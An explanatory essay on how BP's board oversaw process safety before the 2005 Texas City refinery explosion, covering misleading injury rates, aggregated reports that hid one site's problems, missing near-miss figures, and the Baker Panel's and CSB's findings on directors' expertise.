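# Safety expertise on company boards: BP after Texas City, Boeing after the 737 MAX, and the lessons for AI companies

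## What a board does about safety, and what expertise means there

A board of directors oversees a company's managers on behalf of its shareholders. Boards worry mostly about finances, but at a company that refines oil or builds airliners, directors also oversee a technology that can kill many people in a few minutes. A director who came up through banking, law or politics may have no independent way to judge that danger. Safety expertise here means working knowledge of how a company's own technology can cause a catastrophe, and of how to measure and control the danger.

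On 23 March 2005, explosions and fires at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured another 180, according to *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), a report by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the US federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down. Investigators, shareholders and, in Boeing's case, a court later asked what the directors had known about safety and whether they were able to judge it. The boards of AI companies now face similar questions.

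### What directors do and what they leave to managers

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a board's job in the governance principles it issues with the G20. The board chooses the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them if necessary. It guides strategy, reviews budgets and oversees large investments. It also oversees the company's system for managing risk, which covers health and safety as well as tax, data security and many other risks.

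In practice, directors oversee safety by reading papers that managers have written, asking questions about them, perhaps visiting a site, and deciding whether the answers are good enough. They delegate operating decisions, such as how many operators a refinery unit needs on a given morning or how an aircraft's software should respond to a faulty sensor, to the chief executive, who delegates them further. A large company can have many layers of managers between the board and the control room, and most boards meet only a handful of times a year.

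An executive director, such as a chief executive with a seat on the board, is a manager who works for the company full time. A non-executive (or outside) director is not one of the company's managers. Some countries put the two groups on separate boards, but BP and Boeing each have a single board that mixes them. Non-executives are there to judge the managers independently but, as the OECD acknowledges, they do not usually see what managers see. The OECD suggests giving them direct access to people such as the internal auditor and the head of risk, and outside advice at the company's expense. Independence can also conflict with expertise, because the people who know most about how a firm's plants might explode tend to be its current or former employees, whose independence an outsider would question first.

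Boards do much of their closer monitoring in committees, which can read more and ask more questions than the full board can. Nearly every large listed company has an audit committee for the accounts, and some have a committee for risk or safety. BP had the Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee before the Texas City explosion. The OECD says that committees monitor and advise, but that the whole board stays responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise. Directors also have a legal duty of oversight, and Boeing's shareholders later sued, alleging a breach of that duty.

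All of this depends on what managers report to the board. Retired Admiral Frank Bowman, who once ran the US Navy's nuclear reactors, sat on the Baker Panel, the eleven-member independent group that reviewed safety at BP's five US refineries after the explosion. Bowman (2007), in *Written Statement of Retired Admiral Frank L. “Skip” Bowman*, told a committee of Congress that reports began at each refinery and that BP combined the figures as they moved up, so the formal reports at higher levels no longer showed how any single refinery was doing. The board monitored process safety using what corporate management presented to it.

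Combining figures from several sites can hide a serious problem at one of them. Suppose four refineries each finish 95 percent of their safety repairs on time and a fifth finishes 60 percent. The average is 88 percent, which suggests a company that is slightly behind on repairs. Someone who saw only that figure would not guess that one refinery was in serious trouble and was the most likely site of an explosion.

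### Process safety and personal safety

Bowman also explained to Congress the difference between personal safety and process safety, which outsiders often miss. Personal safety covers hazards such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in plants that handle hazardous materials. Handrails, harnesses and seat belts protect individuals, but to prevent an explosion, engineers have to manage corrosion, pressure, alarms, relief valves and the way operators start up a unit.

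Texas City shows that a plant's workers can be injured less often while the plant leaks more. The usual measure of personal safety is the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. The CSB found that before the explosion the refinery's rate was a third of the industry average, and in July 2004 its managers reported a "best ever" rate to the executive in charge of BP's refining. But between 2002 and 2004, the number of times the plant lost containment of its materials rose from 399 a year to 607. The disaster began after operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while the level indicator showed the level going down, and an injury rate doesn't measure whether a level indicator works. The rate also doesn't account for severity, and BP's version counted a death the same as any other injury.

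The sociologist Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety*, points out that nobody would judge how safely an airline flies by how often its staff lose time to injuries. Yet Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, where an explosion killed two workers in 1998, had an impeccable record on lost-time injuries and managed its major hazards poorly. One explanation for the reliance on injury rates, which Hopkins takes from the safety researcher Andrew Hale, is a misreading of the Heinrich triangle, a diagram with many minor accidents at its base and a few major ones at its peak. Reducing minor accidents won't prevent major ones that have different causes, but many commentators have taken the triangle to mean that minor accidents lead to major ones.

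Catastrophes are too rare for a board to measure safety by counting them instead of injuries. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a major explosion each year and another, ten times safer, has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The first has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without an explosion (0.99 to the tenth power), and the second has about a 99 percent chance. The owner of either plant should expect a decade without an explosion, so such a decade is very weak evidence about which plant the owner has. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, warned on the first page of its report that time without an accident does not necessarily show that all is well and can breed complacency.

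Like BP, the US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, focused too much on injury rates and too little on the risk of catastrophe. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas, in 1989, OSHA observed that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by traditional measures, and promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when choosing where to inspect. The CSB found that OSHA's national focus on sites with high injury rates still drew attention away from rare disasters, and that federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspection at any US oil refinery between 1995 and March 2005.

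Specialists recommend counting things that happen often and can lead to a catastrophe. Lagging indicators, such as leaks and near misses, record that a safeguard has already failed. Leading indicators record whether people are doing the work that keeps safeguards sound, such as inspecting equipment by the due date or finishing the repairs that an earlier investigation called for. These measures are much better than injury rates but harder to interpret. Any director can see that a falling injury rate is good news, but most could not tell without help whether 607 losses of containment in a year is ordinary for a refinery of that size or a sign that it is deteriorating.

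### How a board can fail

A board can fail on safety because the facts never reach it. It can also receive the facts and not understand them. Or the directors may understand the danger and do nothing, because acting would cost money, delay a product or start a fight with a chief executive they admire.

Official guidance includes the same elements, though not in quite the same form. The OECD's *Corporate Governance for Process Safety* (2012) lists failings that recur in past accidents: leaders lacked the information they needed, people at various levels lacked the competence to recognise that things were out of control, and companies did not take the necessary action. It also lists a failure to foresee the effects of change, such as a reorganisation. The CSB later advised the boards of offshore oil and gas companies to get adequate and timely information, to have at least some directors with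 the training and experience to assess it, and to be ready to step in.

A board's failure to act on warnings shows a lack of expertise only if the directors could not interpret them. Appointing an engineer is a direct remedy only in that case, when warnings reach the board and nobody there understands them. If bad news does not reach the board, the company needs separate figures for each site, protection for people who report problems, and directors who talk to someone other than the chief executive. If directors see the danger and do nothing, they need more independence or stronger incentives, which technical training will not supply. This matters when interpreting the BP and Boeing cases, because a disaster at a company with no safety expert on its board does not establish that the missing expert was the reason.

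It is often hard to tell from outside why a board did nothing about a warning, because it may not have received the warning, understood it or dared to act on it. In March 2007 Carolyn Merritt, then chair of the CSB, said that BP's top managers and directors "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the warnings in the company's process-safety audits and risk reports, as Claims Journal (2007) reported. People may fail to respond to a warning because they do not understand it or because they would rather not. Bowman left a similar question open about the company as a whole. He told Congress that BP tracked some figures relevant to process safety but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. Failing to understand the figures is a problem of expertise, but refusing to accept them probably isn't. To show that directors lacked expertise,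 one would want board papers that contained the warning, and minutes or testimony showing that the directors discussed it and misunderstood it.

A board without expertise may be partly at fault for the facts it lacks. Someone who knows refineries will ask for the leak figures from each site and notice when they don't arrive. The OECD counts knowing which questions to ask as part of a leader's competence. Still, an expert can ask only about what someone in the company has measured, and has to rely on an honest answer.

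### Where a board can get expertise

The most visible way for a board to gain safety expertise is to appoint a director who has it. In Britain, the Process Safety Leadership Group, which industry and regulators formed after the Buncefield fuel-depot explosion of 2005, recommended that major-hazard companies in general have at least one board member "fully conversant" in process safety management (PSLG, 2009). The CSB gives similar advice to offshore companies. In the COMAH Competent Authorities' *Major Hazard Leadership Intervention Tool* (2022), which British regulators use when they examine the leadership of hazardous sites, the expert's role is to advise the board on what its decisions mean for the hazards. Even decisions that don't look like safety decisions, such as a budget cut, a merger or a bonus scheme, can weaken a plant's defences, and a director is in the room when the board discusses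 them.

A board can also hire an outside adviser. A specialist may have deeper and more current knowledge than any director, and can spend weeks at a plant that a director visits for an afternoon. But an adviser has no vote and normally answers only the questions the client asks. If managers choose the consultant and receive the reports, the board doesn't get a view independent of management's.

Another kind of expertise is general literacy, meaning that every director knows enough to follow a discussion of safety. The OECD has a self-assessment with questions on whether leaders understand the major hazards of their operations, how the company controls those hazards, and whether its incentive schemes favour production over safety. The OECD tells leaders to answer the questions themselves rather than pass them to the safety manager. This literacy will not let directors check an engineer's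 calculation, but it may be enough for them to notice that a safety report contains only injury rates.

These are not really substitutes for one another. If a board has one expert and the other directors cannot follow the subject, they may leave it to the expert. The OECD says leaders can delegate safety tasks but not the responsibility for them. The expert may also know the wrong field. Experience in preventing workplace injuries is not knowledge of explosions, and someone who has spent a career in refineries would be a beginner on flight-control software. How well such knowledge applies in other industries is a matter of judgement, and when the CSB asked BP to set up what became the Baker Panel, it wanted people from other dangerous fields, including nuclear energy and submarines, which is how Bowman came to be on it.

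## What BP's board was told before Texas City, 1999 to 2005

BP took over the Texas City refinery when it merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1999. It was BP's largest refinery, with 29 refining units and about 1,800 BP employees. For the next six years, BP's managers sent the board's safety committee an annual company-wide report on health, safety and the environment. The Baker Panel later obtained the reports for 1999 to 2005, so it is possible to compare what the committee read with what people at the refinery knew.

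### The explosion of 23 March 2005

The CSB reconstructed the accident almost minute by minute. It happened while operators were restarting part of a unit that made high-octane ingredients for gasoline, after a month of maintenance. The accident centred on a 170-foot (52-metre) tower that separated a liquid hydrocarbon mixture into lighter and heavier parts by heating it. The startup procedure called for about six and a half feet of liquid at the bottom, and the level gauge could not measure levels above nine feet.

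The night shift filled the tower to about 13 feet, past the top of the gauge. One alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but a second, independent alarm never sounded. The operator who filled the tower left before his shift ended, and the next crew got a one-line entry in the logbook. In the morning, after a misunderstanding about where to send the products, the control board operator closed the valve that let liquid out of the bottom of the tower. The crew started pumping in more liquid at 9:51 a.m. At 10:47 the only supervisor on the shift who knew the unit well left because of a family emergency, and nobody with experience replaced him.

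For about three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and almost none flowed out. Meanwhile, the level gauge's reading fell from 97 to 79 percent, probably because technicians had calibrated it for a liquid of a different density. The operator thought this was normal for a tower that was heating up. At 1:04 p.m., the gauge indicated 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower actually held 158 feet.

Ten minutes later, liquid spilled over the top into a pipe that ran down the side of the tower to three relief valves. The weight of the liquid in the pipe forced the valves open, and in six minutes they released about 51,900 gallons (196,500 litres). Most of it went to a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases, with a 113-foot stack open to the air. A safer design sends the vapour to a flare, which burns it off, but neither owner had ever connected this 1950s system to one. Amoco replaced the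 drum and stack in 1997 with similar equipment, again without a flare. The drum and stack filled in under four minutes. Liquid then shot out of the top, fell to the ground and evaporated into a flammable cloud, which an idling diesel pickup truck probably ignited at 1:20 p.m.

All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near temporary office trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum. None of the workers needed to be there for the startup.

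Staff had reported the faulty gauge before the startup, but supervisors decided that the schedule left no time to repair it. The same stack had also had eight serious releases in earlier years, which neither Amoco nor BP investigated. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Nobody would expect directors in London to know about the calibration of a level gauge, but it is more reasonable to expect them to know that BP's largest refinery was in bad repair. By 2005 BP had a great deal of internal evidence that it was.

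### Earlier accidents and budget cuts

Over two weeks in 2000, BP's complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had a power failure, a burst steam main and a large fire. No one was killed or seriously injured, which the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, attributed to good fortune. The regulator found that BP had drawn the wrong conclusions from its injury rates and had not adequately measured the danger of a major accident. BP agreed, and told the regulator that injury rates could give "a false sense of security". In its 2003 public report, the regulator also advised corporate directors to monitor major-accident risks. BP therefore had a clear statement of the problem well before the explosion at its Texas City refinery, whose process-safety manager had helped write a 2004 paper on the lessons of Grangemouth.

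In 1999 BP's chief executive set a target of cutting the business units' cash costs by at least 25 percent from their 1998 level by 2001. The CSB found that the manager of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to carry it out in full, but Texas City came close to the target within a year. Amoco had already been cutting costs for most of a decade, and capital spending at Texas City fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000.

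In 2002 a new site director found the infrastructure and equipment "in complete decline" and ordered a study, which went to executives in London. The study recorded more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident. A second study traced the refinery's condition to the fall in maintenance spending. That October the vice president for refining told refinery managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode". Maintenance spending rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, though the CSB attributed much of the increase to breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. BP then set a target of cutting the budget by another 25 percent for 2005.

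Three serious accidents at Texas City followed in 2004. In March a furnace pipe that staff had found thinning and left unrepaired burst and caused a $30 million fire. A contractor fell to his death inside a tower in May, and in September hot water and steam killed two workers. In November the refinery's leaders showed supervisors a slide titled "Texas City is not a safe place to work". In January 2005 consultants from the Telos Group, who had surveyed 1,080 employees, reported an exceptional degree of fear of a catastrophe.

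### From the refinery to the board

BP's written policy required the head of each refinery to send an annual safety report to the group chief executive. In practice, the CSB found, the reports went only as far as the staff of the vice president for refining. The staff combined these into a single report on all of BP's refineries, which no longer gave separate figures for each refinery. That report went to the head of Refining and Marketing, one of the company's three main divisions. The division combined refining with its other businesses in a report to the group chief executive, and a summary for the whole company then went to the board's safety committee.

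Information could also be lost because someone left it out of a report. In its report to the chief executive for 2004, the segment claimed "real advancements" in safety and did not mention the three major accidents and three deaths at Texas City. The segment's leaders knew about them. In October 2004 the head of the refinery had given the segment's chief executive a presentation with photographs of the dead.

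BP also audited process safety at each US refinery every three years. At Texas City, the auditors found large amounts of equipment overdue for inspection in both 2001 and 2004. The audit reports went to the refinery's managers and safety staff. The Baker Panel found that executive management received little or none of this information, although it could have asked for it. The panel also found that BP did not look for patterns across the audits until 2006.

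The bonus scheme at Texas City gave managers another reason to concentrate on injuries and costs. Half of it depended on cost and a tenth on safety, and in 2003–2004 the injury rate was the only safety measure. In 2003 BP stopped counting completed process-safety repairs and other corrective actions towards bonuses. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the refinery's process-safety manager linked this to the change in the bonus formula.

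### What the committee read

The company-wide head of health and safety typically met the committee twice a year to go through the annual report. In these reports, managers named process safety as a key risk, described accidents and admitted that parts of the company were not following the rules. They also gave the committee encouraging injury figures every year.

| Year covered | Process safety and compliance | Injury figures |
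|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Three accidents at Grangemouth; process safety one of three key risks | Deaths down 38%; rate of injuries causing days off work down 17% |
| 2001 | Failure of process equipment still a high risk; a major outage at Texas City | Safety performance in the top quarter of the industry |
| 2002 | Small releases of toxic hydrogen fluoride at three refineries; BP's standards perhaps not fully adopted | Workforce deaths down 25%, deaths of outsiders up 28%; days-off rate down 20% |
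| 2003 | Fire at Texas City in early 2004; process-safety standard applied inconsistently | Injury frequency improved 16% |
| 2004 | "No material improvement" in widespread tolerance of rule-breaking | Injury frequency improved 6% |

Only the reports on 2003 and earlier years could have helped the committee prevent the disaster, because managers wrote the report on 2004 after the explosion and the one on 2005 is dated July 2006. In the report on 2003, managers wrote that the greatest risks at process plants came from releases of toxic or highly flammable material, and that their greatest concern was the effect on nearby communities or "occupied buildings". A year or so later, a flammable release at Texas City killed 15 people in and around occupied trailers.

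Each time managers admitted a problem, they also presented a plan, and the committee learned a lot about new standards but very little about whether anyone was following the old ones. After Grangemouth, managers promised a company-wide standard for process safety. In the report on 2001, they announced that the standard existed. Two years later, they conceded that it was applied inconsistently and that they were writing a stronger version.

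The committee was also supposed to get better figures. In mid-2003, in the report on 2002, managers said they would monitor two process-safety indicators: the percentage of planned inspections that were overdue and the number of times plants lost containment of their materials. None of the later reports, through the one on 2005, contained either figure. The Baker Panel found no sign in those reports that refining managers were collecting and reviewing the data in a way that would let executives act on it.

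Figures for Texas City alone would have been informative but mixed. Losses of containment there rose by almost a quarter between 2002 and 2003, while overdue inspections fell from 2,105 to 1,641. A total for all the refineries might have misled the board, because they counted overdue inspections differently. Toledo counted each overdue point where inspectors measure a pipe's wall thickness, while Carson, in California, counted whole piping systems, each of which can contain hundreds of such points. At the end of 2003 Toledo had 5,644 overdue inspections and Carson had 746, but nobody could tell from those numbers which refinery was further behind.

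Managers still relied on injury rates after the explosion. In the report on 2005, they told the committee that, "excluding the Texas City incident", BP's performance was consistent with its historical trend of improvement.

### The missing near misses

The annual reports did contain one measure relevant to catastrophes. BP counted major incidents, which included deaths, multiple serious injuries and large economic losses. It also counted high-potential incidents, meaning incidents or near misses whose most serious probable outcome was a major incident. An example would be a burst pipe that releases a cloud of vapour that does not ignite.

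A refinery should record more high-potential incidents than major ones, because safeguards or luck should stop most dangerous events from becoming major incidents. The Baker Panel's figures for 2000 to 2005 show the reverse at Texas City, with 5 high-potential incidents and 14 major ones. Cherry Point, BP's refinery in Washington state, recorded 5 high-potential incidents and 1 major one.

Suppose every dangerous event either became a major incident or stopped short and was recorded as a high-potential one. Then 1 in 6 dangerous events (17 percent) became a major incident at Cherry Point, compared with 14 in 19 (74 percent) at Texas City. If the Texas City figure is right, the refinery's safeguards hardly worked at all. More probably, many high-potential incidents went unrecorded, which is the explanation the Baker Panel favoured. At Cherry Point's ratio of five high-potential incidents to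 one major incident, Texas City's 14 major incidents would imply about 70 high-potential ones. This is only an illustration, because Cherry Point's ratio is based on a single major incident, and four of its five high-potential incidents date from 2005. But Texas City's figures already looked odd before the disaster, with 1 high-potential incident and 5 major ones recorded from 2000 to the end of 2003.

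The reason the incidents were missing is less clear. In the Panel's survey of the refinery, 47 percent of operators and 61 percent of contractors agreed that workers generally did not bother to report minor process-related incidents and near misses. Yet Texas City recorded 5,050 ordinary near misses between 2002 and 2005. People were therefore reporting at least some near misses, and the failure may have come later, when staff judged how bad each event could have been. The Panel's consultants found this error at Cherry Point, where staff had underestimated the possible consequences of several near misses and so investigated them less thoroughly.

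The totals the committee received showed none of this. The table lists those totals next to the sums for BP's five US refineries.

| | High-potential incidents | Major incidents | High-potential per major |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company, 2002 | 477 | 63 | 7.6 |
| Five US refineries, 2002 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Whole company, 2003 | 402 | 37 | 10.9 |
| Five US refineries, 2003 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |

The healthy-looking ratio of nearly 11 to 1 combines reports from oil fields, pipelines, chemical plants and refineries all over the world, and a few hundred reports from elsewhere were enough to hide the near-absence of reports from the US refineries. Even the 2003 figure for the five refineries overstates how much most of them reported, since Toledo supplied 9 of the 12 high-potential incidents. However, the company-wide totals covered only incidents related to the "integrity" of plant and equipment,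 while the refinery figures may include other kinds, such as a fatal fall. So one can't safely subtract one set from the other or work out exactly what share of BP's incidents came from its US refineries.

Managers told the committee that their risk plans had brought both totals down between 2002 and 2003. The Panel thought this suggested a lack of understanding, because process accidents are too infrequent for year-to-year trends to mean much. That is certainly true of a single refinery, but the criticism is perhaps a little harsh for the whole company, because chance would not often produce a fall from 63 to 37 if incidents occur independently. The fall from 477 to 402 is harder to interpret, since it could reflect fewer dangerous events or less reporting of them. To find out which, a director would have had to ask for the figures for each site.

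### What an expert director could have seen

A director needed no expertise to spot some of the problems in these papers. Anyone who compared the report on 2002 with the next one could have noticed that the two promised indicators were missing, or that managers were again admitting to the same non-compliance. A director who knew process safety would have been more likely to worry, because they would have known that injury rates were not evidence about explosions and that the missing figures were the ones that mattered. They might also have read the line about occupied buildings and asked which buildings stood close to process units and who was in them during a startup. At Texas City, the answer might have included the trailers, but BP put them up for temporary work, so the committee would have had to ask while they were there.

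The reports also mentioned Texas City by name. The report on 2001 described a major outage there caused by a plant-integrity problem, which managers noted had cost significant revenue. The report on 2003 included the 2004 fire. Two mentions in three years are weak evidence of a problem at a company's largest refinery, but they would have given an expert good reason to ask for the site's records.

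Directors would have seen most of the alarming evidence only if they had made such a request. By mid-2004 BP had the refinery's leak counts and incident figures, the audits of 2001 and 2004, and the 2002 studies of the refinery's decline, but the committee's annual report included none of these. BP would have found it harder to supply regular process-safety figures. When the refinery's operations manager drew up her own list of indicators in 2005, she and her staff had to phone and email the heads of individual units for the data. A director who asked for the figures in 2003 and heard that nobody could easily produce them would have learned something important from that answer alone.

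Better questions would not have uncovered near misses that nobody had recorded or had judged correctly. Figures for a single site could mislead too. Cherry Point reported almost no overdue inspections, but the Baker Panel's consultants went there and found several vessels and numerous pipes overdue. An expert who relied on the reported figures would have ranked it best of the five refineries on this measure. Someone independent of the refinery had to go and look at the equipment to discover the error.

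The board also had a source of information beyond the committee's papers, because the group chief executive was a director. He had set the 25 percent cost target, and in June 2003 consultants' findings that BP's systems for complying with US safety and environmental law were less developed than its competitors' went to his own meeting. It is uncertain how much of this the outside directors heard or asked about. The investigators criticised the board's oversight in 2007, but the Baker Panel had no direct contact with the board and saw only parts of some of the committee's minutes. The panel did not establish whether any director had asked what happened to the two promised indicators.

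## What the Baker Panel and the Chemical Safety Board said about directors' expertise in 2007

Two reports in early 2007 criticised BP's board. The Baker Panel's report, published in January, said only that the board might decide it needed more expertise, and made no finding about what the directors knew. The CSB's report, published in March, found that no BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety.

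The finding about directors' backgrounds is the CSB's, but a reader could easily attribute it to the Baker Panel because it ends a short paragraph in the CSB's report that opens with the Panel's conclusion about the board. The two groups had different jobs and different evidence.

| | Baker Panel | CSB |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 16 January 2007 | 20 March 2007 |
| Subject | Safety oversight and culture at BP's five US refineries | Causes of the Texas City explosion |
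| Evidence | Over 700 interviews, 340,000 pages of documents, a survey of 7,451 workers | 370 interviews, 30,000 documents, tests of instruments |
| Power to assign responsibility | None; its charter ruled this out | Could name causes, but not fine anyone |
| Directors' expertise | The board "may determine" that it needs more | No director had a background in refinery operations or process safety |

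### The Panel's members and charter

In July and August 2005, the Texas City refinery had another two serious accidents, and both times people living nearby had to take shelter. On 17 August the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued the first urgent recommendation in its history, calling on BP to set up the independent panel that became the Baker Panel. BP agreed the same day, paid for the panel and announced its members in October.

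Five of the panel's eleven members knew refineries or chemical plants well. Dennis Hendershot was a chemical engineer who specialised in process safety, and Duane Wilson had been a vice president in ConocoPhillips's refining business. Paul Tebo had run safety at the chemical company DuPont. Irv Rosenthal, a chemist, had served on the CSB's own board. Glenn Erwin monitored refinery safety for the steelworkers' union and had worked at a Texas City chemical plant when Amoco ran it. Three members came from other dangerous fields. Bowman had worked on naval reactors, Nancy Leveson on the safety of software-controlled systems, and Douglas Wiegmann on the psychology of aviation accidents. The remaining three had held political office. Baker was a former US Secretary of State, Slade Gorton a former senator, and Sharon Priest a former Arkansas secretary of state.

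Under its charter, the Panel was to assess BP's safety culture and corporate oversight of safety, and recommend improvements. Its members could have judged whether BP's directors understood process safety, but that was not their task. The Panel was not to "seek to affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event", and it was to leave the causes of the explosion to the CSB. The members decided to measure BP against excellence rather than the law, and said they did not intend their findings for use in lawsuits. Two days after the CSB published its report, Bowman told Congress that the Panel had examined the past mainly as a basis for looking forward.

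The Panel also had little evidence about the directors. It never met the board, although BP's company secretary gave it a presentation on how the board worked. It interviewed John Browne, the group chief executive, and John Manzoni, the head of Refining and Marketing, who both sat on the board. BP's lawyers attended those interviews, and nobody transcribed them or put the two men under oath. The Panel interviewed none of the outside directors, who depended most on the committee's papers.

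### The Panel's finding about the board

BP's board delegated the running of the company to the chief executive, subject to written limits, and monitored whether he stayed within them. Under the two safety limits the Panel quoted, he had to consider how an action's health, safety and environmental consequences would affect long-term shareholder value, and he could not permit unsafe conditions for people working for BP. The safety committee did most of the monitoring for process safety.

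The Panel asked how the board could have overseen process safety effectively when management had no effective system for it. The Panel did not answer directly, but most of its advice to the board was about getting better evidence of conditions at the plants.

The Panel's one formal finding about the board was that directors had "not ensured, as a best practice", that managers put in place a comprehensive and effective system for process safety at the five refineries. The Panel used "best practice" to mean a standard higher than the law. It wanted the board to do more, but said this was not because it believed the directors had breached a legal duty. This does not show that they met their legal duties, because the Panel had said that its purpose did not require it to examine legal compliance, and it did not do so.

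The finding is not about directors' expertise. The Panel does not mention any director's training or career in its three-page discussion of board oversight.

### The Panel's advice on expertise

In Recommendation 3, "Process Safety Knowledge and Expertise", the Panel told BP to make sure that its executive management, the refining managers above the level of a single refinery, and everyone working at the US refineries knew enough about process safety. It did not include the board. The omission was probably deliberate, because the Panel listed the board separately from executive management in Recommendations 1, on leadership, and 7, on safety indicators. Recommendation 3 therefore applied to Browne and Manzoni, as executives, but not to the outside directors.

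The Panel's finding on knowledge was also about managers. The Panel concluded that BP had not effectively defined how much its executives and refinery managers needed to know about process safety. It also recommended that BP appoint a full-time process-safety leader for refining, with substantial experience and enough authority to influence major financial decisions. This would have put an expert fairly high up in BP's management rather than on its board.

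The Panel came closest to discussing directors' expertise in its commentary on Recommendation 9. The recommendation was for the board to monitor the refineries' safety, report on it publicly, and employ an independent monitor for at least five years to check whether BP was carrying out the Panel's advice. In the commentary, the Panel wrote that the board "may determine" that it needs more resources or expertise in process safety to monitor safety well. It told the board to assess what it would need to challenge the performance that managers reported.

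This recommendation is much weaker than a finding that the board lacked expertise. The Panel left the decision to the directors and did not say that any new expertise should belong to one of them, so an outside adviser would have satisfied it. The Panel also wanted BP to give the independent monitor access to people who knew process safety and refining, so the board would have had some expert help even if it appointed nobody.

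The Panel went a little further when it reprinted seven principles from a 2006 report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The principles covered how boards should govern occupational health and safety, and the Panel replaced that phrase with "process safety". Under the principle of director competence, all directors should clearly understand the main process-safety issues in their business and keep developing their knowledge. Under another principle, at least one director should have the job of overseeing and challenging how the company governs process safety.

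The competence principle is the closest the report comes to a standard for what directors should know. It requires general literacy from every director but does not call for a specialist. The Panel offered all seven principles only as "possible guidelines", and it did not say whether BP's directors met them.

### The CSB's finding and recommendation

The CSB was free to say who had failed. It modelled its investigation on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, which had blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the piece of foam that damaged the wing. The CSB therefore traced the causes of the explosion beyond the refinery to BP's head office in London. The first root cause it listed was that BP's board did not effectively oversee the company's safety culture and its programmes for preventing major accidents.

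In its summary, the CSB criticised the board for having no member responsible for checking how well those programmes worked. It criticised directors' backgrounds only in the body of the report, at the end of five pages on corporate leadership, and did not mention them in the summary or the list of root causes.

Those pages are mostly about budgets and responsibility for safety. The CSB wrote that BP's leaders had cut budgets despite serious safety problems at Texas City and had left process safety largely to individual business units, without effective oversight from executives or the board. It cited British guidance from the early 2000s that boards should appoint one of their members as a "health and safety director". It also cited the safety researcher James Reason's view that boards should have designated responsibility for controlling major hazards. The CSB concluded that BP had a safety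 committee but no director with designated responsibility for health and safety leadership "or a background in refinery operations or process safety".

The well-known finding is therefore half of one sentence. The CSB gave no source for it and did not discuss any director's career. The sentence is in the present tense, so strictly it describes the board of March 2007, whose membership had changed slightly since March 2005.

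However, the CSB did base a formal recommendation on it, telling BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and to put this person on the safety committee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2016) explains the reasons for the recommendation and includes the sentence about directors' backgrounds next to the criticism of budget cuts. It also records that the CSB accepted the steps BP had taken instead.

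The CSB's main criticism was that no director was responsible for preventing major accidents, yet it recommended that BP appoint an expert to the board, not that it make a director responsible. The British guidance, as the CSB described it, by contrast recommended a designated director and did not require that person to have worked in a refinery. The Baker Panel had cited the same guidance but mentioned a designated director and an expert director only as possibilities for the board to consider.

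The CSB also made two other recommendations to the board about information. It asked directors to ensure that executives encouraged staff to report incidents without fear of retaliation, and that executives used leading and lagging indicators of process safety. The Panel had asked for much the same, so the two bodies disagreed less about expertise than their separate remarks about the board suggest.

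### BP's directors at the time of the explosion

Sutherland and Browne (2005), in *AGM Statement*, introduced several of the directors to shareholders at BP's annual meeting, three weeks after the explosion. Peter Sutherland chaired the board, and his deputy, Ian Prosser, chaired the audit committee. DeAnne Julius chaired the committee on executive pay, and Walter Massey chaired the safety committee. The other outside directors included John Bryan, Antony Burgmans, Douglas Flint and Tom McKillop, as well as Robin Nicholson and Charles Knight, who were due to retire at the meeting. The executives on the board included Browne, Manzoni, the chief financial officer Byron Grote, and Iain Conn.

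BP's announcements about its newest outside directors are consistent with the CSB's finding. Burgmans was chairman of Unilever N.V., part of the consumer-goods group, and BP (2004) said his career there had "a clear focus on marketing". McKillop ran the drug company AstraZeneca. According to BP's *Directorate Change* (2004), he had joined the chemical company ICI in 1969 and held senior technical and management posts. That work may have taught him something about hazardous plants, but BP mentioned no work in refining or process safety.

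In October 2004 BP announced that Burgmans, the marketing specialist, had joined the safety committee and that McKillop, who had technical experience, had joined the pay committee. This suggests that technical knowledge was not the main qualification for overseeing safety, though one pair of appointments proves little about how BP chose committee members.

Flint had a different kind of relevant expertise, in how boards check on managers. When BP announced his appointment, he was leading a review of the Turnbull guidance, Britain's advice to boards on internal control. The CSB later cited this guidance to argue that directors should review their company's safety controls every year. However, BP planned to put Flint on the audit committee, not the safety committee.

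The careers of Burgmans, McKillop and Flint fit the finding, but they are only a partial test of it because the three were among at least ten outside directors.

The finding is harder to defend for the executives on the board. The CSB wrote that "no board member" had the relevant background, but Manzoni ran the division that contained all of BP's refineries. Conn had studied chemical engineering, started on the commercial side of refining and oil trading, and later held posts in refining and marketing and ran BP's petrochemicals business. A reader who knew only the CSB's sentence would not expect the head of refining to be on the board, although managing a refining business or trading its products is arguably not the same as operating a refinery. The CSB probably had the outside directors in mind, since it told BP to appoint a non-executive.

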